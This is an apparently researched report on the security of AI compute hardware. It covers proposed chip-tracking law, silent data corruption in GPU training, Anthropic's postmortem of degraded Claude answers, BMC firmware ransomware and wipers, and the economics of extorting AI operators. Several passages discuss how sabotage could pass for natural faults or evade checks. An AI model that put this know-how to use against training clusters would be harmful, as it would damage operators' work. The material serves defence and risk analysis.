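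NVIDIA denied that its chips contain back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The regulator presented no technical evidence of one when it announced the inquiry, and a proposal to add tracking to future chips is not evidence that the H20 has an off-switch. But NVIDIA would find it very hard to prove that the H20 doesn't have one, for the same reason that testers struggle to rule out a Trojan. The inquiry therefore supports NVIDIA's point that even talk of hidden controls can make customers lose trust in a manufacturer.

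### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for verifying their location. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Senate version also required officials to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Center feared that this would lead to a compulsory off-switch.

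Later wording moved away from disabling chips. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June for the annual defence bill, would let the Commerce Department choose among several ways to check a chip's location, including inspections at the customer's site, signed statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips, and the timed replies described above. It would not direct the department to require "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, and it would not apply to chips inside the United States. If a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, the department could require a report, but the chip would keep working.

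This protection has a gap, because the clause limits what the Act compels the department to do but doesn't expressly forbid it to choose an off-switch. The amendment also lets officials require "enhanced" mechanisms later, after studying their costs and whether they would introduce new vulnerabilities. Officials must give priority to reducing cybersecurity risks, which would make an off-switch difficult to justify, though perhaps not impossible.

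The effectiveness of location checks is also disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's technical staff had privately agreed that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not comment. Even if tracking is feasible, a timed reply can't show whether a chip in Singapore belongs to Google's cloud or to a Chinese shell company, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones, so a smuggler might have time to move the evidence.

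The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act 42 to 0 (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *UNANIMOUS*). China objected in July 2026, when lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill. It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The measures were not yet law on 9 December, when The Business Times described Congress as on track to pass them within days. The final wording, including on off-switches, may differ from Huizenga's June version. Under the June deadlines, the Commerce Department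 would have a year after enactment, until around December 2027, to introduce the first requirements.

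## Silent errors recorded in working data centres

Chips also give wrong results when nobody is attacking them. Operators of large data centres have been finding faulty processors for about ten years. To detect sabotage, they would have to distinguish it from these ordinary faults.

### Circuits that fail only sometimes

A marginal circuit works under most conditions but fails under others that are still within its specification. Whether it fails can depend on the input, as in binary addition. Adding 1 to 32,767, which is fifteen 1s in binary, sends a carry through 15 positions, while adding 1 to 2 needs no carry. Suppose a carry takes 35 picoseconds per position and each clock cycle lasts 600 picoseconds. The long carry takes 525 picoseconds and arrives in time. If a poor connection at one position adds 100 picoseconds, the carry takes 625, and the chip may store the result before it arrives.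 Most other sums are still correct because their carries are shorter. If a slightly higher voltage shortens the delays by 5%, the long carry takes 594 picoseconds and arrives in time again. Temperature and age also change the delays. Real adders have shortcuts for long carries, but they still have a slowest path that only some inputs use.

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory does not catch a wrong calculation, because it only detects data that changes after it is stored. Amazon's *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics* reports that some of an accelerator's circuits have no error checks.

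Engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, found this behaviour in GPUs that were training language models. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a GPU that repeated one matrix multiplication about 920,000 times. The correct result was −8.58 × 10^20, but the GPU occasionally returned a value near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. When the engineers scaled the inputs up or down, the errors occurred only in certain ranges.

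### Early reports from Google and Meta

Google's engineers became aware of silent errors in 2016 or 2017, according to *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025). Meta noticed them at about the same time. Its engineers later tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty CPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). In one case, a single wrong calculation made rows of data disappear from an application's output.

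During 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, on about 16,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, Meta recorded 419 unplanned interruptions. It attributed six of them to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. Google reported silent data corruption every week or two while training its Gemini models. Both companies could count only the errors they noticed. The technical note *Silent data corruption* points out that Google did not say exactly how it detected these errors, or whether its method caught only large ones.

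### How often accelerators make silent errors

Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 per million chips in Google's data centres produce silent errors. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms. The estimate is a lower bound because the tests miss some faults. Meta (2025) similarly reports about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for random bit flips from cosmic rays and similar causes.

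A defective chip produces wrong outputs only some of the time. Google checked samples of real training work on machine-learning accelerators that it knew to be defective. The median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours of checking, or about one every 45 days per chip. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators with ten such chips would produce a wrong output every four or five days.

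Lei and colleagues counted incidents during training at ByteDance. Their monitoring system, AEGIS, compares the results of calculations that training already does twice, and adds some checks on matrix arithmetic. Over 35 million GPU-hours it detected 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have one every eight days. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, such as a "not a number" result. Meta's six Llama 3 incidents work out at one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, but Meta counted only errors that interrupted its run, so there were probably others that nobody noticed.

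The rate at ByteDance fell from 13 incidents in the first half of the period to five in the second as engineers removed the faulty GPUs. Other manufacturers' chips have the problem too. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent data corruption among the new kinds of failure that Meta had to resolve on AMD's MI350X accelerators, but gives no rate.

### Months before a fault appears

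Factory tests and checks on new machines catch only some of these faults. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a second ByteDance study, reports that only 25% of the company's confirmed cases were found before the GPU entered service. Another 25% appeared within two months and 10% within six months, while 40% appeared after about a year. On one of Google's server platforms, tests before use found just 12% of the defective machines, while crashes and other suspicious signals led engineers to 49%.

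Meta uses three methods to search for faulty chips. The first tests each machine during maintenance and takes 45 to 60 days to cover the whole fleet. The second runs very short tests alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. The third, Hardware Sentinel, looks for software errors that keep occurring on the same processor core, without running any tests. Meta says this third method outperforms the testing methods by 41%.

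Hardware Sentinel did much worse when Zheng and colleagues adapted it to GPUs. They compared several methods on GPUs that ByteDance had confirmed as faulty.

| Method | Share of confirmed faulty GPUs detected |
|---|---|
| Hardware Sentinel | 17.5% |
| GPU-Burn, a common stress test | 20% |
| Watching the training loss and gradients | 25% |
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
| Replaying the original training work | 100% |

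For the replay, engineers restart from a checkpoint and give two halves of the cluster the same data. They fix the order of every calculation, so healthy GPUs must produce identical results down to the last bit, and any difference points to a group of GPUs that contains a faulty one. Replay found every GPU confirmed to be faulty, but the 100% figure excludes faulty GPUs that nobody has found.

Temperatures, clock speeds and ECC error counts looked normal on the faulty GPUs, so engineers usually suspected the software first and could spend days or weeks looking for a bug. In one case they ran the same training job ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss, the error that training tries to reduce, jumped in six of the runs, but not always at the same point. A software bug would normally recur at the same point, so the engineers took the machines offline and found a defective GPU. Meta warns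 that corrupted gradients can take weeks or months to have a noticeable effect.

### Training on faulty machines

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, measured how such errors affect a model. A cloud company lent them 15 servers that had failed its tests because of silent errors. They paired each one with a healthy server and trained identical models on both, using the same data and a fixed order of calculations. Healthy servers always produced identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

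On the worst server, nearly 3% of the values output by one type of layer were wrong, while some servers made no errors in that test. Individual values could be wrong by a factor of more than 100.

The researchers then compared the gradients, which determine how training changes the weights at each step. They copied the correct weights to the faulty server after every step so that errors could not build up, and calculated

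relative error = size of the difference between the two gradients ÷ size of the correct gradient

The largest relative error at any step on any server was 5.1%. An error of that size can rotate a training step by at most about three degrees, so the step still points in almost the right direction.

Without the copying, the weights on the faulty servers gradually drifted from the correct ones. One server made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights began to drift quickly. Most servers drifted at similar rates even though some made far more errors than others, which suggests that training itself amplifies a small initial difference. The loss stayed nearly identical to the healthy server's throughout, so an operator watching only the loss would have seen nothing wrong, though the resulting models were probably about equally good.

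The team also used the servers to fine-tune Mistral 7B, an existing language model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On a set of mathematics questions, the models from faulty servers typically disagreed with the healthy server's model on 35% to 42% of answers. Shuffling the training data differently had a larger effect, changing 57% of answers, and accuracy was similar in every case.

On a reading-comprehension test, the model trained on the healthy server scored 90.8%. Most models from the other servers scored within about one percentage point of that, but one scored 0%. Its loss had jumped near the end of training, too late for it to recover. Two other models had similar jumps earlier in training and recovered.

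Each model in this study trained on a single server, which made the errors more visible than they would be among thousands of healthy machines. But the runs were short, and the frequent comparisons kept the chips less busy, which reduced the number of errors. Meta disputes the idea that training recovers from silent errors by itself, saying this is true of only a limited subset. At ByteDance, one faulty GPU in a job on around 10,000 caused large jumps in both the gradients and the loss, which supports Meta's caution. The typical silent error seems to do little harm, but a few are severe enough to ruin a run.

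### Degraded answers from Claude

Software for accelerators can also produce wrong results on chips that work correctly. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explained why its Claude models had been giving worse answers for several weeks. The company attributed the problem entirely to bugs in its own infrastructure and the software it relied on, not to an attack or a hardware failure.

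| Fault | Began | Main fix | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | 4 September | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs |
| Wrong setting on TPU servers | 25 August | 2 September | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
| Bug in the TPU compiler | 25 or 26 August | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model | The most likely next word sometimes disappeared from the choices |

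Unlike the routing error, the other two faults involved accelerator software. The compiler bug affected how Claude calculates a probability for each possible next word. Some steps of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could disagree about which word was most likely, and that word could drop out. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In August it corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug. A fast method of finding the most likely words sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. The bug also changed with the operations that ran before it and with whether debugging tools were on, so it was as hard to find as a fault in a marginal circuit.

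Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing error affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. The company's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the faulty conversations, and the overlapping faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. If visible faults in a heavily used service can last for weeks, an attacker who changed only a few answers and kept them fluent might go unnoticed for much longer.

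### Unpublished rates and unknown causes

The often-quoted figure of one in a thousand counts defective chips, not wrong results, as Dimitris Gizopoulos of the University of Athens points out on the blog Computer Architecture Today. He adds that companies treat failure rates as "valuable trade secrets". *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025), a study with co-authors at Meta, found no public data on how often silent errors corrupt programs in large fleets. ByteDance's count partly fills this gap, but only for one company. Operators choose what to publish, and a company that suspected sabotage would have good reasons to keep quiet about it.

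The causes are also uncertain. Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to the manufacturer for detailed analysis, and it picks the interesting ones, so they are not a random sample. The manufacturer could not reproduce the fault in 36% of these cases. Sometimes the returned chip was healthy and another chip in the same system had caused the errors. Google attributes the faults to manufacturing defects, including some that get worse early in a chip's life. Zheng and colleagues attribute them to gradual wear from heavy use, although the evidence they cite for the mechanism is an analysis by the manufacturer. Both explanations could be right for different chips.

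### Could sabotage pass for a fault?

Training tolerates small errors, so a saboteur who corrupts random results without knowing which ones matter will mostly cause errors that do little harm. Larger errors do more harm but are also more likely to stop the job or make the loss jump, which alerts the operator. This argument does not cover an attacker who knows the weights and chooses what to change, since Ma and colleagues studied only accidental errors.

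Even a crude saboteur could waste a lot of the operator's time. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a GPU's errors visibly affect the loss in only one of every 10,000 steps, finding it with conventional replay methods could take 2.9 times as much computing as the whole training run. Rare errors may therefore delay a project more than frequent ones. ByteDance's newer replay system resumes training within an hour, but it has to reproduce the error first.

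Natural faults are common enough to hide an occasional attack. At the rate ByteDance recorded, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have 3.7 incidents a month on average. If incidents occur independently, about three months in ten would have five or more by chance, so one extra incident a month would not stand out. The sabotage in Heidary and Joardar's rewired multipliers could be just as hard to recognise, because many of ByteDance's GPUs also developed faults only after about a year.

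Operators can better judge whether an attack caused an error by trying to reproduce it than by counting incidents. For every incident that AEGIS confirmed, Lei and colleagues reproduced the error on the same GPU, as one would expect of a permanent defect. An attacker who stops leaves a healthy chip behind, so an error that never recurs on the same chip is more suspicious. It is still weak evidence of an attack, because one of ByteDance's faulty GPUs passed every test after a restart and failed again a month later.

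AEGIS would also miss some kinds of tampering. It checks for faulty arithmetic, so if an intruder changed a weight before both calculations, they would use the same wrong number and their results would match.

Errors that followed one customer's model from server to server would be another reason for suspicion, because a natural defect stays with its chip. But a software bug can follow a model too. One of AEGIS's alarms came from a bug in ByteDance's own training software, which read invalid data and then overwrote the wrong part of memory.

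## Ransomware and destructive attacks on server firmware

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of criminals holding an AI accelerator or its firmware to ransom, though some victims may have paid quietly. But criminals have demanded money after breaking into servers through their baseboard management controllers (BMCs), which GPU servers also have.

### Ordinary extortion against AI and chip companies

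In 2022 a gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen a terabyte of data from NVIDIA. According to the security company Sophos, the gang threatened to publish some of it unless NVIDIA removed a limit on cryptocurrency mining from the firmware of its 30-series graphics cards. The gang's leverage came from the stolen files, and customers' cards kept working throughout.

Other criminals encrypt the models themselves. In July 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported on ENCFORGE, ransomware that targets AI model files. Researchers at Sysdig, a cloud security company, found evidence of a live attempt to encrypt files on one server but did not publish how many files the attackers encrypted. The attackers got from an isolated software container to the server underneath through a badly secured interface, without attacking hardware or firmware. The researchers estimate that rebuilding an encrypted production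 model could cost $75,000 to $500,000 in GPU time and engineers' work. A victim with an intact backup would lose far less.

In *A Survey of Cloud-Based GPU Threats*, published by the security company Trend Micro, Huq, Lin and colleagues call cryptocurrency mining "by far the most common motive" for breaking into cloud GPUs. They rate denial of service as likely and malware hidden in the GPU as unlikely, though these ratings are expert judgements rather than counts of attacks. Mining earns the intruder money without a ransom negotiation, but only while the GPU keeps running.

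### Incidents: ransom demands through management controllers

In late April 2018, administrators of several HPE servers found a ransom note on the login page of iLO 4, HPE's BMC. According to SC Media's *HPE iLO 4 remote management interfaces targeted with ransomware*, the attackers claimed to have encrypted the hard drives and demanded two bitcoin, which iTnews' *HPE servers targeted by ransomware criminals* valued at A$24,210 (about US$18,000). The victims had left their controllers accessible from the internet. It is unclear how the attackers got past the login, but older versions of iLO 4 had known flaws that let intruders bypass authentication and add administrator accounts.

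Nobody confirmed that the attackers had encrypted the drives. Researchers at the news site Bleeping Computer suspected that the malware might destroy data instead, because the note contained no identification number for matching a payment to a server. The attackers may not have needed one, since each victim seemed to receive a different bitcoin address, which would also have shown who had paid.

A second campaign began that November with ransomware called JungleSec. Paganini reports in *Hackers infect Linux servers with JungleSec Ransomware via IPMI Remote console* that the attackers entered through IPMI, a standard interface for managing servers remotely. One victim had never changed the manufacturer's default password. Another had disabled the administrator account, but the attackers still got in, possibly through a software flaw. They restarted the server in a maintenance mode that gave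 them full control, encrypted its files and demanded 0.3 bitcoin. Many victims paid and never received a reply.

In both campaigns the attackers entered through the controller but held the data on the disks to ransom, or claimed to. The same approach could work against a GPU server with a poorly protected BMC. The operator would be in a much stronger position if the server held only a copy of the model, as many servers that answer users' questions do.

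### Incident: a wiper hidden in the controller

An attacker in Iran went further by hiding malware in the controller's firmware. The Iranian security company Amnpardaz described this malware, iLOBleed, in December 2021 after investigating several incidents since 2020. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021) reports that the malware repeatedly erased the disks of infected servers. After an administrator reinstalled the operating system and restored the data, the malware could erase everything again.

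The malware also protected itself from removal. When an administrator tried to update the controller's firmware, the malware displayed a fake update process and then the new version number, but left the old firmware in place. The deception was imperfect because HPE had since redesigned the real update page.

The attacker's identity and entry route remain unknown. HPE (2022) said the malware exploited a flaw in iLO 4 that the company had fixed in 2017. If the attacker also entered through that flaw, the victims had left it unpatched for about three years.

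iLOBleed is the clearest evidence that someone has used BMC firmware to cause repeated damage outside a laboratory. It was an act of destruction, with no reported ransom demand. But an extortionist with the same malware could have told victims that the wiping would continue until they paid, and reinstalling the operating system would not have helped them.

### Vulnerability: firmware that outlasts a tenant

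The 2018 extortionists and whoever wrote iLOBleed had to break into somebody else's server. Eclypsium tested whether an attacker could instead rent a server, alter its firmware and wait for the next customer. The company called the experiment Cloudborne and described it in *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019).

A "bare-metal" cloud customer rents a whole physical server, without the software layer that normally separates customers from the hardware. On many servers, programs running on the host can send commands to the BMC without a password. Whether these programs can replace the BMC's firmware depends on how well the BMC checks the manufacturer's digital signature, and some BMCs did not check it at all.

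The researchers rented a server from SoftLayer, IBM's cloud service, and recorded its serial number. They changed one bit in a comment inside the BMC's firmware, which marked the altered copy without affecting how the BMC worked. They also created an extra administrator account on the BMC. Then they returned the server and rented others from a different account until they received the same machine. IBM had deleted the extra administrator account, but the altered firmware was still there. The BMC also kept the same main password and the previous customer's logs.

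Eclypsium pointed out that a criminal could have installed harmful firmware in the same way and then disabled the server or demanded a ransom from a later customer. A few months earlier, its researchers had shown that an attack on BMC firmware could permanently disable a server. The Cloudborne test did no damage. The researchers chose a data centre with only a few servers of that type, which made it easier than usual to get the same server back. A criminal would not need to get the same server back, but could not choose the victim.

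IBM learned of the problem in September 2018 and announced a fix on 25 February 2019, the day before Eclypsium published. According to The Register's *After IBM SoftLayer fails to scrub bare-metal box firmware* (2019), IBM said it would now reinstall the firmware of every BMC, erase its logs and change its passwords before giving a server to another customer. It had found no sign of malicious use. IBM rated the problem's severity as low, while Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, rated it 9.3 out of 10. Eclypsium's rating better reflects the possible damage, since a BMC can control the whole server, but it is a poor guide to how often anyone would attempt the attack.

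Many specialist GPU rental companies offer whole servers because this gives better performance. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* warns that malicious firmware could pass between these companies' customers too. This is plausible, but the 2019 experiment covered one type of server at one provider, and it is unclear how many GPU providers now reinstall BMC firmware between customers.

### Vulnerability: CVE-2024-54085

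In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in MegaRAC, BMC software that the firmware company AMI supplies for many manufacturers' servers. An intruder who can reach the BMC over a network can use the flaw to gain administrator rights without a password, by making a request look as if it came from the server itself. A copy of the official record, *CVE-2024-54085*, lists the flaw's severity as 9.8 out of 10.

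Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes how an intruder could then install ransomware, replace firmware, force the server to restart endlessly, or permanently damage the hardware by raising its voltage too far. If a data centre's BMCs share a network, one compromised BMC could help the intruder reach the others. Eclypsium says thousands of servers could end up in a cycle of restarts that staff could stop only by going to the machines.

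On 25 June 2025 CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, citing "evidence of active exploitation". It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, and federal agencies had three weeks to fix it. CISA gave no details of the attacks, and nobody had reported any when Eclypsium disclosed the flaw, according to *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*. Eclypsium's disclosure included working example code that would have made attacks easier, but there is no public evidence that the attackers used it.

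CISA's notice is good evidence that someone used the flaw against a real target. It does not show what the attackers wanted, whether they damaged anything, or whether any of the servers contained GPUs. The copied record lists no known use in ransomware campaigns. There may have been ransomware attacks that CISA didn't know about, although they would probably have come to light more easily than espionage.

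### Vulnerabilities: controllers in GPU servers

NVIDIA's DGX H100, a server with eight H100 GPUs, relies on a BMC. NVIDIA examined a BMC firmware package that is common in modern data centres and found 18 vulnerabilities, including memory management errors and careless password handling. Its researchers worked without the source code, so a capable attacker could have found the same flaws.

Some NVIDIA systems have a second controller, the HGX Management Controller (HMC), for the board that holds the GPUs. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes a flaw in systems with GB200, GB300 and B300 chips that lets a BMC administrator take over the HMC. Possible consequences include denial of service and altered data. NVD's *CVE-2024-0114 Detail* records the same kind of flaw in eight-GPU boards from the older Hopper generation. According to heise online's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture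 conceivable*, NVIDIA has fixed the Hopper flaw and another that lets attackers cause denial of service through the GPU's start-up firmware.

Of the published vulnerabilities, these flaws come closest to allowing a ransom attack on the accelerators themselves. An intruder would first need administrator rights on the BMC, which CVE-2024-54085 provides on servers with vulnerable AMI software. Combining the flaws in this way is possible in principle, but nobody appears to have demonstrated it publicly on a GPU server.

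Many BMCs are still easy to reach. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) reports that HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, presented more than a dozen new BMC flaws in August 2026. Moore found over 86,000 BMCs accessible from the internet, 54% of which had at least one critical vulnerability. Of 126,761 BMCs inside corporate networks, nearly 29% did. The affected products include NVIDIA systems based on OpenBMC, an open-source alternative to AMI's software. In *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), runZero disclosed critical OpenBMC flaws that let attackers bypass the login.

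As many as 75,000 of the BMCs on the internet also had a flaw from 2013 that lets an attacker obtain scrambled password data and guess the password at leisure. In late July, *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026) reported more than 36,000 BMCs with what seems to be the same flaw. The figures probably differ because the scanning methods were different. We can't tell from either figure how many of the servers contain GPUs, and large AI companies are less likely than small ones to leave a BMC on the open internet.

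### Concept: ransomware in processor microcode

Microcode is a layer of instructions inside a CPU that controls how it carries out a program's commands. Manufacturers can update it to fix faults after selling the chip. In 2025 a researcher at the security company Rapid7 described ransomware that would alter microcode. Antivirus programs run on the CPU and rely on it to run their code correctly, so they would have great difficulty detecting such an attack. PC Gamer's *It sounds like a six-word horror story* quotes the researcher as saying that ransomware at this level "will bypass every freaking traditional technology we have out there".

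The security company WatchGuard says that people are still exploring malicious microcode in research settings. It would also be an awkward tool for extortion. A CPU normally loses microcode updates when it is switched off and must reload them at the next start. To keep malicious microcode in place after a restart, the attacker would also have to control the software or firmware that loads it. Someone with that much control could lock the server without touching the microcode. The concept is about CPUs and is not evidence that anyone could do the same to a GPU.

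### Which kinds of damage suit extortion

A victim has a reason to pay only if the attacker can prove responsibility for the damage and seems able to undo it. Some criminals have demanded payment without even trying to make recovery possible. Xbash, malware from 2018, deleted databases and demanded payment for their return, but Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, found nothing in the program that could restore them. The criminals had received 48 payments totaling about $6,000, an average of about $125. The share of ransomware victims who pay reached a record low in the last quarter of 2025, according to figures Google Cloud cites from Coveware, a company that handles ransomware cases.

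| Damage | How the attacker could prove it | Can the attacker undo it? | Victim's alternative to paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted model files | Decrypt a sample | Yes, with the key | Restore a backup or train again |
| Locked firmware | Unlock one server | Yes | Reinstall the firmware, perhaps by hand |
| Burnt-out circuits | Destroy another server | No | Replace the hardware |
| Worn-out GPU memory | Predict the next failure | No | Replace the card |
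| Hidden changes to a model | Reveal one change | Perhaps, but the victim can't be sure | Reload a clean copy or an older checkpoint |

Locked firmware meets both conditions, but paying to unlock it would be worth less than paying to decrypt files. The victim would still have a BMC that criminals have altered, and iLOBleed shows that such a controller can fake its own repair. A careful operator would reinstall the firmware on every server anyway, so paying the ransom would mainly let the operator delay that work. A protected recovery copy of the firmware would further reduce the attacker's leverage. An attacker who stole a key for disabling chips would have more leverage, because reinstalling the firmware on individual servers might not make the chips work again.

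Worn-out memory is a poor basis for a ransom because nobody can restore it. An attacker who wore out memory on several GPUs until they triggered NVIDIA's defect flag could still threaten to do the same to others. But the threat works only while the attacker can reach more cards, and making it alerts the operator, who can then remove that access.

Anyone can demand a ransom by claiming to have secretly corrupted a model, and an operator who finds nothing wrong can't tell whether the claim is true. An attacker could prove it by revealing a trigger word that makes the model give a false answer, but the operator would then know to reload the model. Even after paying, the operator could not be sure that the attacker had revealed every change.

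A model still in training is harder to repair, because no finished clean copy exists. The attacker could offer to reveal when the corruption began, so that the operator could return to a checkpoint from before that date. The operator could test the offer by repeating one day of training on healthy chips, provided the original run used a fixed order of calculations. A mismatch would confirm that something went wrong that day but would not rule out earlier corruption. Checking every earlier day would require repeating that part of the run.

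### What an outage or corrupted run would cost

Suppose an operator rents 10,000 accelerators at an illustrative price of $2 an hour each, which is within the range of rental prices quoted in *Bit2Watt*. The cost of leaving them idle is

cost = number of idle accelerators × hourly price × hours

which comes to $20,000 an hour, or $480,000 a day. An hour of this outage would cost slightly more than the ransom that the 2018 attackers demanded for an HPE server. The formula counts only wasted rent. A company that sells access to its model would also lose revenue, while one that owned its chips would save some electricity.

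The same rate applies to repeated work. If corruption begins on day 20 of a training run and the operator discovers it on day 30, ten days of work are suspect, and repeating them costs $4.8 million. The cost can be much higher or lower, depending mainly on which checkpoints still exist.

| Situation | Accelerator-hours lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 accelerators idle for a day | 240,000 | $480,000 |
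| The same, with 2,000 spares in use | 192,000 | $384,000 |
| Work lost in a sudden stop, with hourly checkpoints | 5,000 on average | $10,000 |
| Corruption found after two days, with a clean checkpoint | 480,000 | $960,000 |
| Corruption found after ten days, with a clean checkpoint | 2,400,000 | $4.8 million |
| Corruption found on day 30, with no clean checkpoint | 7,200,000 | $14.4 million |

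Frequent checkpoints help a great deal after a sudden stop but much less against hidden corruption. Changing from daily to hourly checkpoints would save at most a day of repeated work. Keeping old checkpoints matters more, because if the operator in the example kept only the last three days of them, all would contain the corruption and the run would have to restart from the beginning. The operator also can't rely on copies that an intruder can encrypt or delete.

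Detecting corruption earlier can save more money than adding checkpoints. If the operator spent 5% of the cluster's time checking results, the checks would cost $24,000 a day, or $720,000 over a 30-day run. Finding the corruption after two days instead of ten would save $3.84 million in repeated work, so the checks would pay for themselves if more than about one run in five suffered such corruption and they always caught it that quickly. That is a high rate for deliberate attacks alone, but the same checks also find faulty chips. For errors that do little harm, the $4.8 million cost of repeating ten days of work is an upper estimate, since training often produces an equally good model despite them and the operator may decide not to repeat anything.

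Renting 2,000 spare accelerators costs $96,000 a day, exactly what they save on each day of a complete outage, so keeping them idle for emergencies would never pay for itself in this calculation. It makes more sense to give them less urgent work that the operator can interrupt. They also need to be on a separate management network, or the attacker might lock them too.

These figures limit the ransom worth paying. With eight accelerators per server, the operator has 1,250 servers. If restoring each server's firmware by hand takes a technician half an hour, 20 technicians working around the clock could finish in about 31 hours. If all the servers stayed off until then, the idle time would cost about $625,000. If paying the ransom brought them back after six hours, the idle time would cost $120,000, a saving of about $505,000 before the ransom is counted. If the operator thinks there is only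 an even chance that the attackers will keep their word, the expected saving is about $250,000, and paying more than that would not be worthwhile financially.

An attacker who encrypted the only copies of a model after 30 days of training could demand much more, because replacing the model would cost $14.4 million. With the same even chance of recovery, paying a ransom of up to $7.2 million could look worthwhile to the victim. This difference helps to explain why criminals would usually prefer to encrypt files. Even an attacker who controlled every BMC in the data centre might make more money by using them to reach the model and its backups than by locking the servers.

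## Protections for stored and computed data

Operators need several protections, because memory protections do not catch faulty arithmetic and checks on the arithmetic do not catch weights that were already wrong. Each protection uses more memory, slows computation or requires extra hardware.

### The cost of present error correction

On an RTX A6000, the check bytes for ECC take up about 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes. They sit in a separate region of the same memory, so reading them uses some of the memory's bandwidth. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues measured a bandwidth loss of up to 12%, which slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. On a card that rents for $2 an hour, that slowdown costs 6 to 20 cents an hour. This is a low price for stopping single-bit flips, although GPUThor has since defeated ECC on this card.

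### Codes that repair several flips

A code can repair more bit flips if its valid patterns differ in more places. To repair two flips and detect three, the patterns must differ in at least six places instead of the current four. One standard design needs 17 check bits for every 16 bytes of data, compared with eight now, so the extra storage would rise from about 6% of the data to 13%.

Such a code would probably have repaired nearly all of the 94 uncorrectable errors that GPUThor caused on the A6000, and it would have detected the three flips that led to silent corruption. The attacker would have caused about one crash instead of 94. A stronger attack might still produce four flips in one block.

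Many servers use a code called Chipkill, which spreads each block of data over several memory chips so that the system can rebuild it if one chip fails. *GPUThor*, by Lin and colleagues, suggests Chipkill for GPUs. But a GPU reads each block from a single memory chip, and *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* calls this type of correction "expensive and impractical" for GPU memory. That study exposed memory to a neutron beam and used the patterns in the resulting errors to design codes with lower overhead. These codes should work well against natural errors, but Rowhammer flips may not follow the same patterns.

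### Correction inside the memory chip

HBM2e, HBM3 and GDDR7 chips have their own error correction, which can repair a single bit flip before the data leaves the chip. GPUHammer reports no flips in its tests on an A100 and suggests that this on-die correction may have hidden some.

Hidden repairs also leave the operator without a warning. HBM3 partly solves this. According to Synopsys' *What Designers Need to Know About HBM3*, it reports with each read whether it found no errors, repaired one, repaired several or left some uncorrected. It can also scan itself for errors during refreshes. On-die correction does not stop several flips in the same block, and researchers have already flipped bits in ordinary computer memory (DDR5) that has on-die correction.

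### Refresh Management

Refresh Management (RFM) is designed to prevent bit flips by counting how often programs open rows in each memory bank. *Not so Refreshing* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two limits on this count. At the lower limit, the memory controller (the circuit that sends commands to the memory) can give the chip extra time to refresh rows at risk. At the upper limit, the bank accepts no more requests until a refresh has reduced the count.

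The count covers a whole bank, so it shows heavy use but not which row is under attack. The chip must still estimate which rows to refresh by sampling, as target row refresh does. Semiconductor Engineering's *Maximize Uptime And Improve TCO* reports that HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, adds Directed Refresh Management, which allows refreshes of particular rows.

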